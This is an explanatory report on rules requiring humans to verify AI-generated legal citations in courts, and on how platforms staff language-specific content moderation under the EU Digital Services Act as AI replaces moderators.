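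The most complete rule comes from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a paper filed there will certify that a human has independently verified all three things and that the paper complies with the other rules. The September proposal covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the court extended it to all filings after public comment. The court may treat an unverified argument as abandoned, strike the filing or end the appeal.

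Since September 2026, Ontario has required lawyers to sign a statement that each authority in a factum (the main written argument) is genuine and stands for what the lawyer says it does, according to Mondaq's *Ontario's New AI Rules* (2026).

| Rule | Covers | Authority exists | Quotation accurate | Supports the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, 2023 | Text drafted by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
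| Northern District of Texas, 2024 | Briefs prepared with AI | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
| Ontario, September 2026 | All factums | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Texas Supreme Court, preliminary approval | All filings | Yes | Must not be fabricated | No |
| Tenth Circuit, January 2027 | All filings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these rules sets a test of competence for the person who checks. The Sixth Circuit came closest to a rule on who may check when it held that Howe or another lawyer, not "staff", had to supervise the AI's work. Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined and was almost certainly able to carry out all three steps, but he admitted that he hadn't done them adequately.

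### What the American Bar Association asks

US lawyers must also follow their state's professional conduct rules, which are usually based on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). Formal Opinion 512, issued by the ABA's ethics committee in July 2024, explains how the model applies to generative AI. The opinion doesn't bind any court, but judges cite it.

The committee says the duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool she uses can and can't do, but not to become an expert. How much she must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, if she has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found it accurate, she may not have to read every contract in a larger set that it summarises.

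The duty of candour towards the court does not allow this kind of sampling. Before filing, the lawyer has to review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a controlling case. This goes beyond the Tenth Circuit's list, which does not cover omissions.

Under the opinion, a firm's managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and its supervisors must make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained and follow those policies. A partner therefore has duties of her own when a junior lawyer uses AI on work she assigned.

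Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends instructing the AI tool and checking the result, but not for the hours it saves her. The committee added that a flat fee set for work done by hand may be unreasonable if AI does most of it. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises much of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. Unlike an hourly lawyer, a lawyer on a flat fee earns nothing extra for checking the AI's work, and the opinion's pressure to lower her fee leaves her less money to cover that time.

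State bars began issuing guidance before the ABA did, and they disagree on how much checking is enough. New Jersey's guidelines call for lawyers to verify all information that AI generates. Florida compares the tool to a non-lawyer assistant whose work the lawyer must review. Under California's guidance, a lawyer must remove false results and also apply her own judgement to what remains. The ABA's sliding scale is the most practical of these for a firm with thousands of documents. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a lawyer can tell herself that an expensive tool from a reputable publisher, like the one that produced Howe's draft, needs little checking.

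### Ayinde and the people who run law firms

English courts took a similar position in two cases about lawyers who had cited judgments that didn't exist. In the first, a very junior barrister working with Haringey Law Centre, a legal charity in London, had put five fictitious cases into a claim against the local council. The solicitors described these as "minor citation errors". Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the legal team to pay some of the council's costs and referred them to their regulators, according to New Law Journal. He could not establish that AI was responsible, so a rule covering only AI-generated text might not have applied, but the ordinary duty not to put fake cases before a court applied whatever their origin.

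A more senior court then considered this case together with another in the High Court judgment *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the second case, the solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

The judges decided against contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. The junior barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify them, but she seemed to have been working beyond her competence, and the judges had questions about the people who trained her, supervised her and gave her the work. They concluded that guidance alone was not enough. Heads of chambers (the shared offices from which barristers work) and managing partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties. New Law Journal's *Hazards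 of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) adds that in future cases the court will ask whether they took such measures.

This resembles the AI Act's requirement that a deployer appoint competent overseers and support them. An employer can decide who checks which work and how much time they get. A head of chambers has less control because barristers are self-employed, but she can make sure that a newcomer has access to a legal database and an experienced colleague to ask.

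The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, then considered whether court documents needed their own rules on AI. Its consultation paper of early 2026 provisionally proposed that legal arguments need no declaration about AI if they name a lawyer who takes responsibility for them. It proposed stricter rules for trial witness statements, where AI might replace the witness's own words.

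### Counting hallucination cases

Charlotin's database is the best record of how often this trust fails. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation usually isn't enough, though Charlotin includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He doesn't try to track every fake citation.

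On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. The total had been 1,455 in mid-May, so it grew by half in under five months, though some of the added cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. Other countries have far fewer cases. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a June news report, gave 173 for Canada, 74 for Australia and 59 for Britain.

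Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the American entries in the database. People representing themselves account for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 in 2026 as of October. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, since many courts just warned the lawyer. The 158 entries with a dollar figure, which can be a fine or the other side's legal costs, have a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.

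Courts have recently gone beyond financial penalties. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. Five days later, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute over legal fees, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* recounts. Both sides' briefs contained citations invented by AI, so the court could not rely on either side to check the other's work.

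Judges still differ considerably in how severely they sanction lawyers. A Brooklyn judge held in October that a lawyer had breached Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but upheld a decision only to warn him. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that sanctions under the rule are discretionary and should be no harsher than deterrence requires. Judges give considerable weight to a lawyer's candour, as in *Mata*.

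### What the count can't show

The rise from 207 to 361 could mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, that more of them use AI, or that more judges look for fakes. The database doesn't include the total number of AI-assisted filings, so it can't show how often they contain hallucinations. Suppose American lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in the first nine months of 2026. If every document with a hallucination led to a published decision, 361 decisions would mean about one faulty document in 2,800. If only one in 50 did, there would be about 18,000 faulty documents, or about one in 55.

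The counts also can't show which tools are safe. Only 117 of the 587 entries for lawyers identify a tool. ChatGPT appears in about half of those, and products sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40, but nobody knows how many documents lawyers wrote with each. Direct tests give a better idea. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), which the Sixth Circuit cited in *Farris*, found that specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The tools have changed since those tests in 2024. The researchers also counted answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support as hallucinations, so their figures include failures at the third step.

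### Which step failed

Fabricated citations are the most common type of error in the database, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to a Social Science Space analysis of entries up to December 2025. So most sanctioned filings seem to have failed at the first step, checking that the cited case exists, which someone without legal training could have done on a free website.

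Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that AI now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. All the cases cited for them were real, so a lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have found no errors. One quotation was attributed to the opponent's own brief. The Fifth Circuit ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been open about using AI.

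The published decisions probably understate failures at the third step. A judge who looks up a case and finds nothing can be certain that something has gone wrong. A real case that doesn't support the argument looks like ordinary weak advocacy, which courts see every day and seldom punish. Lawyers can also disagree in good faith about what a judgment means. The count is therefore much better evidence about lawyers who didn't look up the cases than about those who looked and misjudged them, and the second group is the one whose competence is in doubt.

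### People without a lawyer, and firms without a library

Most people in the American part of the database don't have the reviewer that the rules assume. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), connects this with the cost of lawyers, which most Americans can't afford. A tenant facing eviction who turns to a free chatbot may have no better option.

Courts can't handle this shortage the way the AI Act handles a deployer with no competent overseer, because they can't tell a person to stop defending himself. They let him sign his own filings instead. Connecticut's rule applies to him as it does to lawyers, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the penalties can end his case. He can do the first two steps if someone explains them and tells him where to look, but the third requires legal training, and he used the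 chatbot because he had none.

A court could help by checking the tenant's citations itself. Daniel Linna, a law professor quoted in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, points out that federal judges already have the research tools to do this. If a clerk's software flagged, on the day of filing, any citations it couldn't find, the tenant could correct them before anyone relied on them. This check wouldn't catch bad legal advice the chatbot gave him about real cases.

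Small firms can check citations more easily than they once could. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed a limited research subscription, but free sites such as CourtListener and Google Scholar carry the text of most published federal judgments, and the National Archives carries many English ones. A small firm may still lack a citator, a paid service that shows whether later courts have overruled a case. It may also have nobody to give the draft a second reading, whereas in a large firm a junior lawyer and a partner might each read it before it is filed.

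### What checking costs

Time is probably the scarcer resource. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and for each one a lawyer needs a minute to confirm that it exists, four minutes to compare the quotations and 15 minutes to read enough to judge whether it supports the argument. The whole check takes ten hours. If AI cuts the drafting time from 20 hours to five, she saves five hours overall if she completes the check, and 12.5 hours if she skips the third step.

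Part of that saving is only work postponed. A lawyer who does her own research reads the cases before she cites them, so she has done the third step by the time she starts to write. With AI, the citations come first and she has to read the cases afterward, when the brief already looks finished and would look the same if she skipped the reading.

At $300 an hour, a full check costs $3,000, the same as the median penalty or costs award in the database. If one unchecked brief in 20 led to such an award, skipping the check would save $3,000 and cost an average of $150. Financial penalties alone would be a poor deterrent at those odds. Suspension, the loss of a client's case and a permanent entry in a public database are more frightening, and judges seem to be relying on them more.

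Other people have to do the checking that lawyers skip. A federal standing order in Texas, reproduced by FindLaw, describes a "creation-response imbalance," in which a chatbot produces false statements of law much faster than a court can work out which parts are true. In *Fletcher*, the judges went through the online summaries of every case in the brief to try to trace quotations that had no source.

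Software could do much of the first two steps. Computers are more reliable than tired people at tasks like comparing a quotation with the text of a judgment, and Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker. But the Tenth Circuit's rule requires a human to verify even that the authority exists. A lawyer who reads a checker's report and opens the cases it flags may satisfy the rule, but its wording doesn't make this clear. It would be a pity if lawyers spent their limited time confirming page numbers by hand and had less left for reading.

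### Work that juniors used to do

Castel mentioned junior lawyers and law students because checking citations is traditionally their job. Students who edit American law journals spend much of their time on it, and new lawyers do it for partners. They pull each source, check the quotations against it, and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Someone more senior then tells them what they got wrong.

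The last part trains junior lawyers. A junior who has checked several hundred propositions against the cases cited for them learns how broadly a judgment can be applied. She learns very little from confirming that volume 715 has a page 975, so the profession can leave that to software without losing much. A duty to verify the third step could in principle preserve this training, since somebody has to read the cases.

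But juniors also used to find the cases. A junior who only checks the AI's citations gets no practice in noticing which cases are missing. She will also make mistakes at the third step for years, so a senior lawyer has to review her work, which adds to the ten hours. If the firm skips that review, it has a signature from someone who was not yet able to judge, much as in *Ayinde*. It is also unclear whether firms will keep hiring juniors to do this. No court rule requires them to, and lawyers have no minimum practice requirement like the one for mammography. Most American states require some hours of continuing education each year, but a lawyer can keep her licence without reading any judgments.

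### Whether special rules help

The Fifth Circuit's argument against a special rule is that courts already have the powers they need. *Fletcher* supports this, since the court punished the lawyer under rules that don't mention AI. Special orders also have drawbacks. They vary from judge to judge, and it can be unclear whether they cover a program that only corrects grammar. A lawyer who is required to disclose on the first page that she used AI might also choose not to.

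However, the Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better" despite its reminder. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) reports that the reminder itself mistakenly cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), about forms in bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), about lawyers' conduct. The error stayed on the court's website for more than two years, and a large law firm copied it into its analysis. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error, which anyone who opened the rule would have noticed.

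Supporters of special rules argue that a list of concrete checks is easier to follow than "reasonable inquiry", especially for people without lawyers. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) makes this case but concedes that the effect is unproven. The record so far isn't encouraging, because Starr's court has had orders on AI since 2023 and *Fletcher* still lists a case from that district among recent filings with hallucinations.

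The Tenth Circuit's final text seems the best available option, because it names the three steps and applies them to every filing. Nobody has to prove that AI was involved. Ritchie couldn't prove it, and it is uncertain in most of the database's entries. The rule would have covered the Fifth Circuit's own error if a lawyer had made it. It adds almost nothing to what a conscientious lawyer already does, and a reckless one may sign it without reading it, so it will probably mainly help people in between who don't know what checking involves.

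Since briefs are public, researchers should be able to measure the rule's effect. If 2% of briefs in the Tenth Circuit now contain a citation that fails one of the first two steps, and the rule halves that share, they would need about 2,300 briefs from before January 2027 and as many from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. Software could check them for such citations in a few days, with a person confirming what it flags. Lawyers would have to read the cited cases to check the third step.

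## Content moderators and languages under the EU Digital Services Act

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that software removed 94.1% of them without human review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates content moderation by online services, from web hosts to social networks. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

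The reviewers are content moderators, who decide whether a post breaks the law or the platform's own rules. They need to know those rules and understand the post. For example, software might classify a Maltese proverb about what happens to thieves as a threat and delete the post. A moderator who speaks Maltese would recognise the proverb, but one who reads a literal English translation might also take it for a threat.

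### What happens when a user complains

The Act lets a platform delete the proverb automatically, as long as it tells the user why and whether software made the decision. A person has to be involved only if the user complains, which she can do for at least six months. Under Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions, but the Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified".

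The Act doesn't clearly require a person to look at every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholars, argues that the word "supervision" leaves room for staff to oversee the complaint system without examining each case. Recital 58 slightly supports the stricter reading because it says that complaint systems that use automation should be subject to human review, but it refers to the systems and not to each decision. On the looser reading, a supervisor could set the rules for an automated complaint system and check a sample of its results without seeing every complaint.

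One reason to prefer the looser reading is the amount of work needed to review everything. The European Commission has counted 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through platforms' internal systems. If these complaints arrived evenly over two years, reviewing them would occupy about 1,800 full-time reviewers across all the platforms at two minutes per complaint, or about 8,900 at ten minutes. But TikTok alone reports 3,738 moderators for the EU, so the platforms together could probably employ enough people to read every complaint, although finding reviewers who can read Maltese would be harder.

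The platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users challenged, or about 50 million decisions. The error rate across all their decisions may be lower, since people are more likely to complain when they have a good case. A supervisor who checked only a sample of decisions could still have missed many of the errors that complaints corrected.

### A duty to publish numbers

Article 42(2) applies only to very large platforms and search engines. As Prighter sets out, these services must specify in their reports the people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, including those who handle complaints. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support, and give indicators of accuracy for each official language.

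Article 42 requires disclosure but sets no minimum number of moderators. A platform with no moderators for Maltese complies by reporting zero. It would then have to explain how the "appropriately qualified staff" required by Article 20 supervise complaints about Maltese posts, but Article 20 doesn't mention language, and the platform could reply that its staff use translation software.

Platforms must report at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, early reports were hard to compare because their formats varied so much, and the Commission introduced a common template in July 2025. Platforms published their first reports using the template in February 2026 and a second set in August.

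X's *DSA Transparency Report* for one April-to-September period, which predates the template, gives a particularly detailed breakdown by language. It counts 1,275 moderators worldwide, listing each under one primary language and some again under secondary languages.

| Language | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | not listed |
| German | 69 | 71 |
| French | 67 | 74 |
| Spanish | 15 | 41 |
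| Portuguese | 5 | 22 |
| Italian | 1 | 2 |
| Bulgarian | 1 | 1 |
| Irish, Latvian, Polish, Greek, Croatian | 0 | 1 each |
| Estonian, Maltese | 0 | 0 |

Almost 88% of the moderators had English as their primary language. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many moderators it has. Polish, with nearly 40 million speakers, and Irish, which few people use online, each had one moderator.

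Platforms with more staff cover more languages, but not always all of them. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok had cut its English, French and German teams and added people who weren't assigned to any language.

### Why the counts mislead

Even X's table doesn't show how many of its moderators speak German. If the 71 people in the second column don't include the 69 in the first, the total is 140. But for every language that appears in both columns, the second number is at least as large as the first, so the second column may include everyone in the first, which would make the total 71.

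The common template hasn't solved this problem. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) audited the first reports on the template from eight large social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. A moderator who speaks three languages can appear under all three, so the figures for each language add up to more than the workforce. X reported more English speakers than moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% of them work exclusively in it. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them a language and didn't explain what they do. TikTok used country codes for seven languages, listing Irish, for example, under the code for Ireland.

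The counts also may not show which regions' content moderators handle or how many hours they work. X's 1,275 moderators handle posts from the whole world, and Meta uses some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU. A contractor who spends one day a week on Estonian posts may count as much as a full-time employee. The counts also don't show whether a moderator reviews complaints, removes spam or checks advertisements.

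A regulator would most like to know how much work each moderator has. But *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the Act's database of moderation decisions, points out that platforms don't have to report the language of the content they moderate. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found that none of eight very large platforms disclosed it voluntarily. A platform can therefore report ten Estonian-speaking moderators without revealing whether they make 100 decisions a day or 100,000.

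The disclosures on qualifications have a similar weakness. X describes classroom training, supervised work on live cases, quality audits and refresher sessions, but gives no results from any of them. It also reports how long people had been in their current role, and 422 of them, about a third, had been there for less than a year. These figures add up to 1,329, 54 more than the number of moderators X says it has.

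### One moderator for 92,000 posts a day

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* estimated moderators' workload by combining moderator counts from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024 with independent estimates of how much people post in each language. The estimates for X used a dataset of 375 million tweets. According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, X had 27 moderators for every million English posts a day, or one for every 37,000. It had one moderator for Bulgarian, in which people wrote 92,000 posts a day.

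The Bulgarian moderator therefore had about two and a half times as many posts as an English one. (The Media Leader also reports that Bulgarian had more moderators than English relative to its volume, which these figures contradict.) If one post in 1,000 needs human review, each review takes two minutes, and moderators work 220 days a year, an English moderator would have about two hours of review each working day (61 posts), compared with about five hours for the Bulgarian moderator (153 posts).

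A small language can have enough moderators for its volume of posts but too few for emergencies. If a platform has one Bulgarian-speaking moderator who works seven hours a day, she is on duty for less than a fifth of the hours in a year. A threat posted in Bulgarian on a Saturday night waits until Monday, or someone who doesn't speak the language handles it. Keeping one Bulgarian speaker on duty at all times would take six people, who would have enough work for about an eighth of their time.

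Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts, or roughly 7.2 million a day. On the same assumptions, each Italian moderator would have almost 400 hours of work per working day, enough for 57 people. Software or people who didn't speak Italian must have decided nearly all of these cases.

The study also estimated that 16 million X users in the EU, or 14% of its EU users, live in countries for whose language X had no moderator. LinkedIn had 8 million such users and Snapchat 7 million. The figure for X overstates how many people posted in a language that no moderator covered, because on average only 31% of tweets in those countries are in the uncovered languages. Much of the rest is presumably in English.

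### Errors by language

The accuracy figures should show whether moderation is worse in some languages. Platforms must report three measures for their automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall values for the second half of 2025.

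| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

Facebook's system missed almost half of the posts that broke the rules, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because so few posts break the rules. If we take YouTube's numbers literally, about one item in 93 broke the rules and the system missed nearly all of them, yet it was almost 99% accurate. A system that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate. Recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, ranged from 0.15% to almost 99%, which suggests that the companies measured different things.

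Only some platforms gave the breakdown that Article 42 requires. Pinterest gave none, and Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it gave figures by country instead. This hides the problem in countries with several languages. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and a figure for Estonia combines Estonian with Russian, the first language of roughly a quarter of the population.

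X's older report measured errors by how many users complained and won. This method misses errors in the languages reviewers know least. If the person who handles complaints doesn't understand Maltese, she will uphold wrong removals, and X will count them as correct.

There is less evidence about human moderators. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* showed people objectionable and neutral posts, in the original Mandarin and in English translation, and asked whether they broke Facebook's rules. English speakers who read the translations judged the harm differently from native Mandarin speakers. As with hospital instructions, the problem may be worse in smaller languages such as Maltese, although translation software has improved.

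Under Article 21, users can also challenge a platform's decision before an independent body that a national regulator has certified. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland, reviewed platforms' decisions to leave reported hate speech online. It overturned 70% of these decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube.

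These rates are high, but they come from disputes that someone thought worth pursuing, so they don't measure how often moderators are wrong in general. The bodies also may not cover the smallest languages, because a body can be certified if it is able to work in just one official EU language.

### Arabic, Catalan and other languages outside the 24

Article 42 covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so platforms don't have to report how many moderators they have for Arabic, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian or Catalan. Each of these has far more speakers in the EU than Maltese, which is an official language. Using the official languages makes the rule easy to apply, but they have little to do with which languages people post in.

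According to internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021, the company's enforcement against terrorist content in Arabic was wrong 77% of the time. In 2022 the consultancy BSR, which Meta had hired to examine its moderation during the previous year's conflict in Israel and Gaza, found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones. One likely cause was that Meta hadn't always sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood their dialect. Both findings predate today's models.

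Moroccan and Algerian Arabic differ so much from Gulf Arabic that a speaker of one may misunderstand the other. They are among the main varieties of Arabic in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. A platform that reported "12 Arabic moderators" might have nobody who could judge a Moroccan insult. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, included these dialects in a study of moderation in four languages with little AI training data. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that X had about 7% as many moderators per post for Arabic as for English.

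### TikTok replaces moderators with AI

Several platforms have cut their moderation staff since the Act took effect. According to the Daily Dot, X had 2,294 moderators in its first report in 2023, including 81 who mainly spoke German and two who mainly spoke Italian. Its later report listed 1,275 moderators, 44% fewer than in the first.

TikTok's EU total fell 41%, from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. The template changed between the two reports, so part of the drop may be due to different counting. The fall happened before 2026, as the total rose by 64 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The latest count predates the cuts that TikTok announced in July 2026.

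In 2025 TikTok decided to close its Berlin moderation team of about 150 people and cut jobs in London, 300 according to Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, and more than 400 according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. For the July 2026 cuts in Ireland, Israel gives 667 jobs, while TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* and Capital give about 300. Another 720 jobs are at risk at Covalen, an Irish contractor that moderates for Meta. Some of the work is moving to other countries, so AI isn't replacing all of these people.

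TikTok says it is reorganising to strengthen its global safety operations and use new technology. It told The Independent that automated systems identified and removed 97% of the material it took down between January and April 2026, and that 99% of what AI removed was taken down before any user reported it. AI also spares people from watching violent videos all day.

But these percentages don't measure whether the removals were right. If the software began deleting harmless videos, the automated share would go up. The percentages also leave out harmful videos that nobody removed.

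Moderators quoted by Capital said the software wasn't ready. They said it mistook hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood, and struggled with users who combined emojis to get around the rules. The software threatened their jobs, so they had a motive to criticise it, but TikTok could check these specific claims against its own records.

The Berlin moderators went on strike in July 2025 with support from the union ver.di. They wanted severance pay and longer notice, and complained that they had trained the systems that were replacing them. In London, TikTok announced the cuts shortly before moderators were to vote on union recognition. Unions accused the company of trying to prevent the vote, which it denied. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that some of the dismissed workers were still contesting the cuts.

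The Digital Services Act doesn't apply in Britain, but cutting moderators in London can affect how TikTok handles an English post in Dublin, because the company assigns content to moderators by language rather than country. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned that the cuts could put users at real risk.

### What the Commission has done

Article 42 sets no minimum number of moderators, but the Commission can use Articles 34 and 35 to demand more. These articles require very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, taking account of regional and linguistic differences, and to reduce those risks. The Act lists "dedicated resources for content moderation" among the possible measures. If hate speech in Maltese was spreading on a platform that had no moderators who spoke Maltese, the Commission could argue that the platform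 had failed to reduce a known risk. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has used the published numbers at least once. In May 2024 it formally asked X for information about its moderation resources, after a new report showed that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% and its coverage from eleven EU languages to seven. The Commission might not have noticed these cuts without Article 42, which is the best argument for a rule that only requires disclosure. But the request did not restore the four languages, since X's later report still lists only seven as primary languages.

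The Commission went further on complaints, preliminarily finding in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram didn't give users a proper way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It objected partly because users apparently couldn't explain their side or add evidence. If so, even a moderator fluent in the post's language would have only the post to judge by.

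The Commission has several investigations open into TikTok, but staffing isn't among the subjects listed in eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, which covers the period up to February 2026. The subjects listed are recommendations, age checks, elections, data access for researchers and the protection of minors. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings that TikTok's accounts for minors aren't safe enough. A failure to protect minors could be partly due to a lack of moderators, but the Commission's objection is to the design of public accounts and recommendations.

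### Whether language models can replace native speakers

Nicholas and Bhatia describe in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* how companies have claimed for some years that multilingual models can moderate dozens of languages. The models learn patterns mostly from languages with a lot of text and apply them to languages with little. If this works well enough, a platform doesn't need a moderator who knows Maltese.

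The claim is stronger than it may sound, because few platforms would otherwise employ six Maltese speakers. The realistic alternative is often an English speaker reading a translation or, on a Saturday night, no reviewer at all. A current language model may well recognise a Maltese proverb that the English speaker would miss. It also works at all hours and applies the same rules to every post.

The models may be worse in small languages, though. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more data alone wouldn't fix moderation in languages that AI developers have neglected, because the models' design and the way they break up text suit English. They work less well with languages that build long words out of many parts, as Estonian does, and with posts that mix two languages, as many Maltese posts do. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, but how much they have narrowed it has to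 be measured separately for each language.

Slang also changes. When a harmless word becomes an insult, native speakers hear about it from friends or the news, but a model misses the new meaning until someone labels examples or updates its instructions. *Trading nuance for scale?* also found that automated moderation tends to be faster and more uniform than manual moderation, which is more often specific to a country. Uniformity is a drawback when the law differs between countries, as it does for Nazi symbols.

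Even if a model is good at Maltese, a platform needs people to confirm it, because someone has to read posts the model didn't flag to learn what it misses. Suppose one post in 100 breaks the rules. A random sample of 10,000 Maltese posts would contain about 100 violations, and if the model caught 52 of them, its true recall (the share of all violations it catches) would probably lie between 42% and 62%. At one minute per post, one person would need about five weeks to read the sample. If only one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, the same precision would require reading 100,000 posts, which would take one person more than a year.

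A second model could do some of this reading and pass only the doubtful posts to a person, who would still have to check a sample of the posts on which the two models agreed. Two models trained on the same few Maltese texts are likely to misinterpret the same proverbs, and neither would mark those posts as doubtful.

Checking a model therefore takes fewer native speakers than moderating every post, but it still takes some, and they have to be good. For the smallest languages, platforms could share reviewers, as hospitals could share translators. If eight platforms funded one team of six Maltese speakers, each would pay for less than one person, and the team could cover urgent cases around the clock and audit the models in quiet hours. Contractors already moderate for several companies, so this wouldn't need a new kind of business.

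The Commission could encourage this by adding two lines to its template. For each language, a platform would report how many native speakers checked posts to produce its accuracy figures, and how many posts they checked. A recall of 98.7% would then be easier to judge, because a platform that had checked no Estonian posts would have to enter zero beside its Estonian figure.

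## Whether review mandates train future experts or create jobs that consist only of checking

Most review mandates are written as if qualified reviewers already exist, and they don't address where future ones will come from. A platform needs Maltese speakers to check whether its software handles Maltese correctly, hospitals need medical translators, and courts need lawyers who have read the cases.

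Review mandates could help train future experts by keeping up demand for them after machines have taken over most of their work. On this hopeful view, demand raises experts' pay, higher pay draws people into training, and employers give these beginners the junior work through which they learn to judge. If employers don't provide that work, the mandates may mainly create checking-only jobs, in which a person approves or corrects machine output and never does the underlying work.

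### Wanting review without hiring reviewers

Checking work usually takes fewer hours than doing it, as translators who correct machine drafts have found, so employers can value human review and still need fewer people. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing, IT, media and business services between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that beginners usually do. A random half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest about tasks that need judgement, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers.

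On a scale from 1 to 5, the average likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a beginner was 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about half a point lower for the complex ones. The managers rated the importance of human review at 4.3 for the standardised tasks and slightly higher for the complex ones.

Before reading the scenario, respondents had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Almost two thirds expected no effect, but 31.3% expected to hire fewer beginners and only 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected to hire fewer and 10.1% expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people, partly because somebody has to oversee the AI.

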